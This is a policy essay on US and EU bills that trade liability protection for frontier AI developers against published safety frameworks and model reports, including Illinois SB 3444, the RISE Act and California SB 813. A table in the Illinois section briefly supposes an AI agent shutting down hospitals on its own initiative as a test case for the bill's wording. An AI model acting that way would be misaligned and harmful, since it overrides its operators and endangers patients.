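# Published AI safety reports as a condition for legal protection: what they must contain and whether they can be verified

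## What does it mean to make legal protection depend on published reports?

Some American bills would protect developers of powerful AI models from either certain lawsuits or further regulation if they publish an account of how they handle severe risks and a report on each model they release. The clearest example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444). It would shield a developer from liability for a disaster its model contributed to if the developer had published both documents, followed its own published safety rules, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

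Bargains of this kind cover frontier models, which are very large general-purpose models. Statutes usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, most often 10^26 operations. Judging such a bargain requires knowing what the documents are and what injured people could have won in court without the bargain.

### The two documents

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its frontier models. It sets out the tests the company runs, the results that would count as dangerous, and the steps the company would then take. Statutes also use the names "frontier AI framework" and "safety and security protocol". A transparency report covers a single model and summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results. The developer publishes it when the model comes out, often under the name "system card" or "model card". Much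 of the trouble with making legal protection depend on these documents arises because the developer writes both itself.

Both grew out of voluntary practice. Model cards were at first short fact sheets that developers released with a model to describe its purpose, test results and known weaknesses. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One of these, quoted in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), was to work toward "information sharing among companies and governments" on matters such as dangerous capabilities. Partly on this basis, *Catastrophic Liability* concludes that thorough documentation of tests and safety measures is already the accepted standard of practice for frontier developers. A promise to work toward sharing information is weak support for such a strong conclusion.

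Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and those without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed that their frameworks would include the thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable and the steps they would take to stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk under those thresholds.

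California and New York made the practice a legal requirement in late 2025. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, a separate measure from SB 3444, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). California's legislature had earlier passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties or for damage above $500 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The expert report he then commissioned barely addressed liability, as Stein and Harris (2025) complained in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*. California went on to require disclosure without changing who pays for a disaster.

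### How an injured person sues

Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue for compensation, even without a special AI statute. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and this duty applies to AI developers too, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

In a hypothetical case, a small group uses a frontier model to help make a toxic gas, releases the gas in a railway station and kills 150 people. The developer had published a safety framework on its website, in which it promised to test every finished model for its ability to help with chemical weapons. On the day it released the model, it also published a transparency report stating that the tests had found no serious danger. But its staff had run the tests on an earlier version, several weeks before training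 ended, and nobody outside the company knows this. The attackers have no money, so the families of the dead sue the developer.

Under strict liability, the families must show that the model contributed to the deaths and that the case falls into a category where they need not prove the developer was careless. One such category is abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to recognize new activities of this kind. Defective products are another category, although products liability in practice mixes strict and fault-based rules, and it is unsettled whether an AI model is a product at all. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* holds that ordinary negligence is, for now, the only tort liability that clearly applies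 to AI developers. Plaintiffs' lawyers hedge by pleading both strict liability and negligence. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes a suit over a teenager's suicide in which the parents did this against the company behind the chatbot.

To prove negligence, the families must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that this led to the deaths, and that the harm was foreseeable. A court may relieve the developer of liability by treating the attackers' misuse as an intervening cause, if the developer could not have foreseen it. The published framework helps the families on this point, because a company that promises to test for chemical weapons can hardly claim that it never considered the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in products cases have long admitted a company's own safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of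 what it knew or could foresee.

Carelessness is harder to prove because the evidence is in the company's files. The families would have to get the test records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. They would then have to persuade a jury that testing the finished model would have led to safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped the attack.

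Recklessness means going ahead in conscious disregard of a serious risk. If an engineer forgot to rerun the tests, the developer was probably negligent. If a manager learned that the finished model answered chemistry questions more freely and ordered the release anyway, the families have evidence of recklessness. They could also ask for punitive damages, which, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out, are unavailable for ordinary negligence. Intent requires that the developer wanted the harm or knew it was practically certain to follow, which the families could not expect to prove here. A shield that protects developers unless they acted recklessly or intentionally therefore removes the families' best claim, negligence.

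### Protection in court, from strongest to weakest

Immunity blocks the lawsuit itself, however careless the defendant was, unless a statutory exception applies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers nationally, would give this kind of protection to assessors but not to developers. Licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that would examine the largest developers, would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person could sue one only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not, and could not begin discovery until the organization had had a chance to ask for dismissal. If the developer in the invented case had immunity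 on these terms, the families would have to allege willful misconduct before seeing any internal emails, and what happened with the earlier version might never become known.

Legislatures can also attach conditions to a protection this strong, which makes it a safe harbor. SB 3444 does this, and one of its conditions is publishing reports.

An affirmative defense lets the lawsuit proceed but gives the developer a way to win it. According to USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition*, the defendant must raise the defense in its formal answer to the complaint or lose it, and must prove the facts behind it. Suppose a statute gave developers a defense to negligence if they had published both documents and followed the framework. The families would still have to prove negligence. The developer would have to prove that it tested the finished model as promised, and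 on these facts it could not. If the statute required only publication, the developer would win by showing that it had published both documents.

Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, once a developer proves that it published its reports, the court presumes it was careful unless the families bring evidence to the contrary. If they bring none, the judge tells the jury that it must accept the presumed fact, according to the State Bar of Michigan. The effect of contrary evidence varies. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally.

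In a negligence case, the plaintiff would have to rebut the presumption, but plaintiffs already have to produce evidence of carelessness. A presumption of the federal type therefore arguably adds little to the families' task, and they would rebut it once they had the test records. A presumption has more force where it keeps its effect after contrary evidence comes in, as under the *Indiana Rules of Evidence*, or where a statute requires especially strong rebuttal. It could also interfere with Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly flawed behavior alone.

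A legislature can combine protections of different strengths. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a full safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse for developers that join a private oversight scheme. In one variant, developers would have only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection, for harm above a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. A gas attack that killed 150 people might well exceed that ceiling. SB 3444, by contrast, shields developers only from liability for the very largest harms.

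Under the weakest protection, the documents are simply evidence that a court may weigh with everything else, which is roughly the position where no special statute exists. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could answer a charge of recklessness by showing that it followed standards and ethics guides. That may not be enough against a charge of negligence, because courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient. Juries also sometimes disagree with regulators. Lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup have cost its makers more than $10 billion even though regulators had deemed the product safe, a result that *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes as strange. The families could also put the same framework and report before the jury as evidence against the developer.

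### Protection from regulation

Two other protections concern rules rather than lawsuits, although they can affect a lawsuit indirectly. One is deemed compliance, a clause that treats a developer as having met one rule because it met another. SB 3444 has such a clause, and the developers it covers include those that agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements. In the invented case, the developer would show that it had a similar framework and had accepted the European requirements, and the court might never consider what was in its transparency report.

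Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the new California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers would survive. Negligence law looks like one of these, so the families could probably still sue, but Illinois officials could no longer enforce the reporting duties in SB 315. Preemption would apply whether or not a particular developer had reported anything. The whole industry would get relief from state reporting duties in exchange for a national one.

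### Published, accurate, followed

Three questions arise about any developer that claims protection: whether it published the documents, whether they are true and complete, and whether it did what its framework promises (adherence). Anyone with a web browser can check publication. Checking whether the documents are true and complete requires the test records, and checking adherence requires knowing what the staff did.

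The developer in the invented case published every required document. But its report was misleading, because readers would assume that the tests covered the model on sale, and the company broke its promise to test the finished version. Skipping the final tests without saying so caused both failures, but either can occur without the other. If the company had admitted in the report that it skipped those tests, the report would have been accurate, but the company would still have violated its framework. A company can also run every test it promised and then misstate the results.

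A developer with a weak safety framework could meet requirements for publication, accuracy and adherence by promising very little, keeping the promise and reporting on it truthfully. Negligence law could hold that developer liable, because a jury decides whether its precautions were reasonable. If a statute replaces the jury's inquiry with publication and adherence requirements, no one judges whether the precautions are adequate unless a regulator or licensed assessor has that job.

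### A duty to report and a reward for reporting

A legislature that wants developers to publish these documents can penalize those that don't or offer legal protection to those that do. The FRONTIER Act relies on penalties. A developer that failed to publish a required document would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody had been harmed. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a year without publishing could cost the developer up to $365 million. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in to the scheme could sue. Publishing the document would not give the developer a defense against the families.

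SB 3444, as introduced, does not penalize a developer that publishes nothing. That developer goes without the legal protection and faces ordinary tort law. A company that thinks a disaster is unlikely, or that it has a good chance before a jury, could reasonably decide not to publish. Officials would have reason to read the reports as soon as they appeared if publication were a duty, but when it is only a condition for protection, perhaps nobody examines them until people have died and their families have sued.

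Whether the law requires reports or rewards them also changes how the families can use a failure to report. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred. A duty to report may therefore strengthen the families' case against a developer that ignored it, while a reward for reporting weakens their case against one that complied.

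There is still an argument for the reward, because the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers or disclose them. Whatever they write down may be used in court. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because of this effect. His remedy, though, is regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure developers investigate the risks properly.

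## How would Illinois Senate Bill 3444 have worked?

The main provision of SB 3444 is a single sentence that sets out the legal shield and its conditions. The rest of the six-page bill defines terms, lists what the published documents must contain and gives developers other ways to qualify. The bill stalled in committee in May 2026, so no court interpreted it, and lawyers could reasonably read several of its clauses in more than one way.

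### Which developers and which disasters

Under the bill, a developer is any person or organization that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer, so the bill would not have protected it. If a startup had put the model from the gas attack into a chemistry app, the families could still have sued the startup for negligence.

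A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if its computing cost exceeded $100 million. WIRED expected this to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and PPC Land suggests that this makes the Illinois shield narrower than it first appears. The shield may not stay narrow, because the compute threshold is fixed and more companies will pass it as computing gets cheaper. SB 3444 would then have protected more companies, whereas a law that imposes duties would regulate more of them.

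Under the bill, a critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled." The harm must also come about in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it, and the crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence. Soliciting or abetting such a crime also counts.

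| Disaster | Critical harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps attackers make a gas that kills 150 people | Yes | Chemical weapon, more than 100 victims |
| The same attack kills 60 people and seriously injures 30 | No | Only 90 victims |
| Human hackers use a model to shut down hospitals, and 200 patients die | Probably not | No weapon on the list, and people directed the attack |
| An AI agent shuts down the hospitals without anyone telling it to | Probably | A human who did this would be committing a crime |
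| An agent running a power grid makes an innocent mistake that costs $2 billion | Probably not | An innocent mistake is not normally a crime |

Under the size threshold, the families of 90 victims could have sued the developer for negligence, while the families of 150 could not, so the developer would have been safer in court after the worse attack. The definition also does not require all the victims to come from one incident, so a developer facing suits over several smaller attacks might have tried to combine their victims to reach 100.

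The provision on autonomous conduct would have reversed the usual courtroom positions. To claim the shield, a developer would have had to argue that its model did something a human could go to prison for. The families would have had to argue that the model made an innocent mistake or that a person was in charge all along. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended or knew, and the bill contains no method for applying that to software.

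SB 3444 would not have blocked most existing lawsuits against AI companies. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, testified that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children's suicides (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). A suit over a single death falls far below the bill's threshold.

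### The main route to protection

A developer using the main route would have needed to meet four conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, with the required contents.
- It adhered to that protocol before it released the model.
- It published a transparency report, also with required contents, when it released the model.

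A developer that met all four conditions would have defeated any claim in negligence or strict liability, since neither requires intent or recklessness. The bill's broad wording might also have stopped the state from suing to recover its emergency response costs. A developer that missed any condition would have been subject to ordinary tort law, under which the families would still have had to prove their case.

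In the hypothetical gas attack, the developer published both documents on time but broke its promise to test the finished model. It therefore failed the third condition, and the families could have sued for negligence if they had found out about the broken promise. If the developer had promised only to test its models "during development", the same conduct would have met the condition and the families would have lost their negligence claim, even though the risk to the public was the same.

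The recklessness condition would also have made it legally risky for a company to publish a frank report. Wisor testified that at least three leading AI companies had disclosed, in their own safety evaluations, that their models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. A company that published such a finding and released the model would have met the publication condition. After an attack, however, the families could have quoted the report to show that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. A vaguer report would have given them less to quote. In its defense, the company would have pointed to its safeguards as proof that it took the danger seriously. Since the bill does not define recklessness, a court would have had to decide whether the release was reckless.

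### Ways to qualify without meeting the document conditions

A developer could have skipped both documents and the adherence condition if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risk of causing critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The earlier evaluation would have had to be "substantially similar" to what the bill required.

This exception makes sense for minor updates, since a company that corrects a model's spelling shouldn't have to repeat months of biological testing. Each new model must also resemble one that the developer evaluated, so a company could not justify its fifth update by comparing it with an unevaluated fourth. But the developer would decide whether a model differs before testing it, and testing is how developers find unexpected abilities. The word "reasonably" would at least have let a court ask whether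 a sensible developer would have expected a difference, which is close to the negligence inquiry that the shield was supposed to remove.

The developer in the invented case could have tried to use this exception. It tested an earlier version of the model, and it could claim that it foresaw no material change in the last weeks of training. The bill does not specify whether an unfinished version counts as a separate, previously evaluated model. If a court had accepted that it does, neither the broken promise nor the misleading report would have affected the developer's legal protection.

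A developer could also have qualified for legal protection in two other ways, both of which required it to have "produced" a protocol in a manner substantially similar to the bill's. Because the bill uses "produced" rather than "published", it is somewhat unclear whether the developer would have had to make the protocol public.

On the European route, the developer would have agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which PPC Land reports was final on July 10, 2025. A company that had already signed the code for its European business would have gained protection in Illinois with no added burden. The clause requires only that the developer agree to the requirements, and does not withdraw protection if the developer then breaks them.

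Under the federal route, the developer would have signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, such as tests of cyber and biological risk. The agreement would also have had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly available models. The developer would then have certified to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement met these terms.

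Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft have signed agreements with CAISI, the federal government's AI evaluator, for testing before release. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that CAISI's announcement of the agreements later disappeared from its website. It is unclear whether the agreements would have satisfied the Illinois bill's terms.

The federal route's requirements do not depend on what the tests find. If an agency had discovered that a model gave clear instructions for making nerve gas, the developer could have released the model the next day and still met the requirements. The families would have argued that the developer was reckless, and the government warning it ignored would have been about the best evidence they could have.

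Even that answer was not entirely certain, because of the wording of these two routes. The exception for similar models lifts only "paragraphs (1) and (2)" of the main rule, which are the document conditions. But a developer on the European or federal route counts as having complied with all of subsection (a), which also contains the condition about intent and recklessness. Read literally, the shield might have covered a developer that signed the European code and then recklessly caused a disaster. The bill should have been clearer on this point, although a court would probably have rejected the literal reading because a legislature is unlikely to have meant to protect deliberate mass killing.

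### The effect of other states' laws and federal law

A developer could also have complied with SB 3444 by complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's law was already in force by then, having taken effect in January 2026 according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If a court found California's rules similar enough, a developer that met its existing duties there would have gained protection from Illinois lawsuits without telling the public anything new. That undercuts the idea that the bill was a trade, because Illinois would have given up its residents' negligence claims in exchange for documents that California already required. This route was stricter than the European one in one respect, because the developer had to actually comply with the other state's rules.

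The whole Act would have stopped applying once the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The bill does not specify how much overlap is enough. On a broad reading, one federal rule about publishing safety frameworks would have ended all of it, including the shield.

Developers could therefore have lost their protection just as they came under federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would give immunity to assessors but not to developers, would probably have had this effect by making the two documents compulsory, ending the Illinois Act and leaving the families free to sue for negligence again. The clause also does not address a disaster that happens before the federal law takes effect but reaches court afterwards. A company deciding how much insurance to buy could not have relied on the protection for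 long.

### What the bill left out

SB 3444 would not have created a regulator or required an existing one to read the documents. The attorney general's only task would have been to receive certifications from developers on the federal route. Nobody would have approved a protocol before the developer relied on it, and no outside auditor would have checked whether the developer followed it. The protocol would have had to describe "whether and how" the developer used third parties to assess risk, so a developer could apparently have written that it used none.

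The bill also would not have penalized a developer for publishing a poor protocol. The developer could have lost its legal protection if the protocol omitted a required topic, but a protocol that covered every topic with weak commitments would have qualified.

The most serious gap is that the developer had to adhere to its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", with no matching condition after release. The protocol did have to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model and respond to critical harm. But many of the safeguards start to matter only at about the time of release, because the public can hardly use a model in an attack before then. Suppose a company promises to watch for users asking about chemical weapons and to suspend their accounts. It keeps every promise up to launch day, then cuts the monitoring team two months later to save money, and attackers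 use the model the following spring. The company would have kept its legal protection unless the victims' families could prove that cutting the team was reckless.

SB 3444 also has no insurance requirement or compensation fund to take the place of the lawsuit, so the families of the 150 dead would have had a claim only against attackers with no money and perhaps against other businesses involved. In comments to Politico relayed by PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI proposed making AI companies carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

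### The case for the bill

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. Two weeks later it reached the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, which he chaired. When he presented it there on April 9, Cutinello described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor of the bill. PPC Land, citing WIRED, reports that she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws can help if they lead toward a common federal system. Another OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, told the subcommittee that a patchwork is hard on smaller companies and that some firms might leave Illinois if it became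 a "compliance outlier".

These are reasonable arguments for letting one set of documents satisfy several governments, as the European, federal and other-state routes would have done, but not for a liability shield. California did not change its liability rules, so a state that abolished negligence claims for disasters would itself have been an outlier. The argument about smaller companies is even weaker, because few small companies spend $100 million on computing for one model.

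A better argument available to supporters was that negligence law gives poor guidance to a developer trying to behave well. No court has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. After a catastrophe, a jury would judge the company's tests knowing that people had died, and almost any test that missed the danger would look inadequate. A developer that wrote down its precautions in advance, took them and disclosed the results has some claim to know whether the law protects it. But this argument depends on someone checking that the precautions were good ones, and the bill did not assign anyone to do so.

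### The opposition and the bill's collapse

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, publicly opposed the bill in April and confirmed its position to Fortune. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is an exaggeration, since the shield would not have covered smaller harms or, on the sensible reading, reckless ones. Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome, because it was backing a competing bill, SB 3261, at the time.

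Two law professors gave Munis more precise objections. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness against companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and often treats their state of mind as irrelevant. Comparing AI development to explosives is fair, but courts have not yet put it in that category, so in practice the families mainly stood to lose negligence claims. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to the exchange itself, calling the publishing requirement "very weak" and the legal protection for extreme events nearly total. His objection fits the bill's text better, especially since the bill gave developers many ways to qualify through something they were already doing.

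Wisor also told WIRED that the Secure AI Project had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90 percent opposed an exemption. PPC Land repeats the figure but does not give the question's exact wording or the sample size. As Wisor described it, the question was about exemption in general and did not mention published safety plans, recklessness or the 100-victim threshold. It is believable that an overwhelming majority would oppose an unconditional exemption, but the poll is weak evidence of how the same people would judge a conditional one. The group that ran the poll was also campaigning against the bill.

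By mid-April, Cunningham himself was backing away from the liability shield. According to PPC Land, he wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would still hold corporations responsible for negligence.

OpenAI followed in May, when Niedermeyer wrote in Illinois Senate testimony obtained by Transformer, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval.

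That explanation doesn't fit the bill's text well. The bill required publication only as a condition for the shield, so without the shield it would have given developers no reason to write either document, and there would have been nothing left to coordinate. In OpenAI's favor, a spokesperson had told Politico in April that the company wanted penalties for non-compliance like those in California and New York, which SB 3444 lacked. OpenAI may therefore have been moving away from the bill before the criticism peaked.

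The Senate extended the subcommittee's deadline three times. On May 22, the last deadline, it sent the bill back to Assignments, the committee that routes bills to other committees. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) records no vote at any stage. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI backed and which succeeded the bill Anthropic had supported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists SB 3444 as in committee, with a single sponsor and no action since the May 22 referral.

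## What other kinds of protection have laws and bills offered?

SB 3444 would have given developers strong legal protection in return for two documents that no official had to read. Two other bills would have protected developers from lawsuits in return for fuller disclosure or an outsider's approval. The measures that became law give developers much less, usually some protection from fines or a piece of evidence in their favor.

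### Immunity when a professional uses the product

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals with everyday mistakes. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on June 12, 2025. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The bill has no compute threshold or minimum number of victims, so it would cover a small company's contract-review tool as well as a frontier model. It would also cover a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

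An "error" includes any false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. Foreseeability is central to negligence, so the immunity would remove many of the claims a plaintiff might otherwise win. Like the immunity in SB 3444, it would not cover reckless or willful conduct.

In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it fails and what work it suits. The model specification is the set of instructions that shapes the product's behavior, including the hidden prompt the model receives before a user types anything and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.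 SB 3444 did not require anything like the model specification.

The U.S. Senate bill's requirements for developers have two weaknesses. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", a standard that becomes easier to meet if the whole industry publishes less. The bill also has no adherence condition, so a developer does not have to promise to keep running the safeguards it describes in its model card.

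The bill does at least cover the period after release, giving a developer 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its tool for reading X-rays misses small fractures in children. If a radiologist relying on the tool misses one on March 20, the company keeps its immunity, unless selling the tool in the meantime was reckless. If the miss happens on April 10 and the documents still lack the warning, the family can sue, but it must show that the missing update caused the injury. That claim fails if the radiologist never reads the documents, because a radiologist who doesn't read them would have missed the fracture anyway.

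Unlike the families in the gas attack, this family has another possible defendant, the radiologist. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, stresses that professionals would keep their duty to verify what the system produces and stand behind their advice. The family could therefore recover from a radiologist who was careless. But a radiologist who checked the tool as carefully as any good colleague would is not negligent, and the family would then bear the loss.

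Senator Lummis's office says existing liability rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. The announcement gives no example of a company holding back a product for these reasons. Lummis was right that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", since people could still sue over fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or uses outside professional work. But within professional work, the bill would override every state's negligence law.

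The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

### California's SB 813, from a shield to a piece of evidence

Between March 2025 and September 2026, the liability clause in California's SB 813 narrowed from near-immunity to a rule about evidence. The earliest text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In March 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text entirely with a plan for certifying AI.

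Under the March version, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Senator McNerney's office described the standards as voluntary and said companies that met them would receive "certain legal protections". A defendant in any suit over personal injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defense if an MRO had certified the product at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this defense a "certification shield".

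Unlike SB 3444, this version of SB 813 required an outsider to judge that the developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices both before and after release. The certificate had to be in force when the injury occurred, so a company that dismantled its safeguards after launch would at least risk losing it. But the protection was also broader, because only intentional misconduct defeated the defense, whereas SB 3444 would have left reckless developers open to suit. SB 813 also set no minimum number of victims.

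The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how broad the defense was. If a company noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, neither the company nor the software's developer would have been liable. The only penalty in the bill was that the MRO could lose its designation.

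Fathom, which sponsored the bill, and 21 individuals wanted this version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, so independent experts should write and update the standards under government supervision. In their view, the legal defense would give developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme.

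Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, answered that courts can already take good standards into account. It said a company that followed an MRO's meaningful rules could argue in court that it had taken reasonable care, but injured people should not lose their claims because an MRO wrote poor rules. Plaintiffs' lawyers earn their living from such claims, but the argument is sound on this point. Developers would still not know before a disaster whether their precautions would count as enough, which is what they most want to know.

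A coalition of child-welfare and technology-policy groups also objected to the shield. It gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have escaped liability if an MRO had certified the system, even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

The committee's staff also worried about incentives. A company using a certified product would have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might help prove intentional misconduct. The MROs would have competed for customers, and a lenient certifier is attractive to a company that wants protection. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one MRO, could not have modified its plan, and would have relied partly on the MRO's audit of its own independence.

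Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it offered their members protection. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to run the scheme. TechNet, the industry group that later testified for SB 3444, preferred established standards bodies and thought industry would have too little say in the MROs.

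McNerney agreed to weaken the clause, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. Under the amended bill, certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and companies that only used the product would no longer have been protected. A plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so, like the federal type, it would have made the plaintiff's task only slightly harder.

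Even so, the bill stalled when the California Senate Committee on Appropriations held it on May 23, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that designating MROs might bring significant costs for the state's Department of Justice.

When SB 813 returned in January 2026, it no longer included the liability clause. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no such provision, although its cost estimate still mentions the old presumption. The MROs had become independent verification organizations under a new state commission. TechNet now objected, correctly, that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", because the legal defense had been the main incentive.

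That summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed a much weaker clause for a July 1 hearing, among several changes made in response to feedback. By then the registered opponents were business groups, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce. Consumer Attorneys and the coalition that had attacked the shield were no longer listed.

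Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Developers need not hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable. Senator McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the bill as a voluntary framework and does not mention legal protection.

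Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this. If the gas attack happened in California and the developer had hired an auditor, the developer's lawyers could tell the jury so. The families could reply that the auditor had looked at the earlier version of the model.

The clause makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed" but doesn't mention what the auditor found, so a company might try to take credit for an audit it failed. A court would presumably want to hear the findings too. It is also unclear which audits will qualify. An earlier draft had a commission publish safety standards, but the final law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for auditors and convene working groups on standards.

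### Signing the European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act offers developers an easier way to satisfy their regulator through codes of practice, which Article 56 provides for and which explain in more detail how to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

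A provider may rely on such a code to show compliance until a harmonized standard is available. A harmonized standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

The code does not carry that presumption. A signatory can use the code to explain how it complies, but the Commission may still decide that the company fell short. A company that refuses to sign has to devise another adequate way to comply and persuade the Commission that it works.

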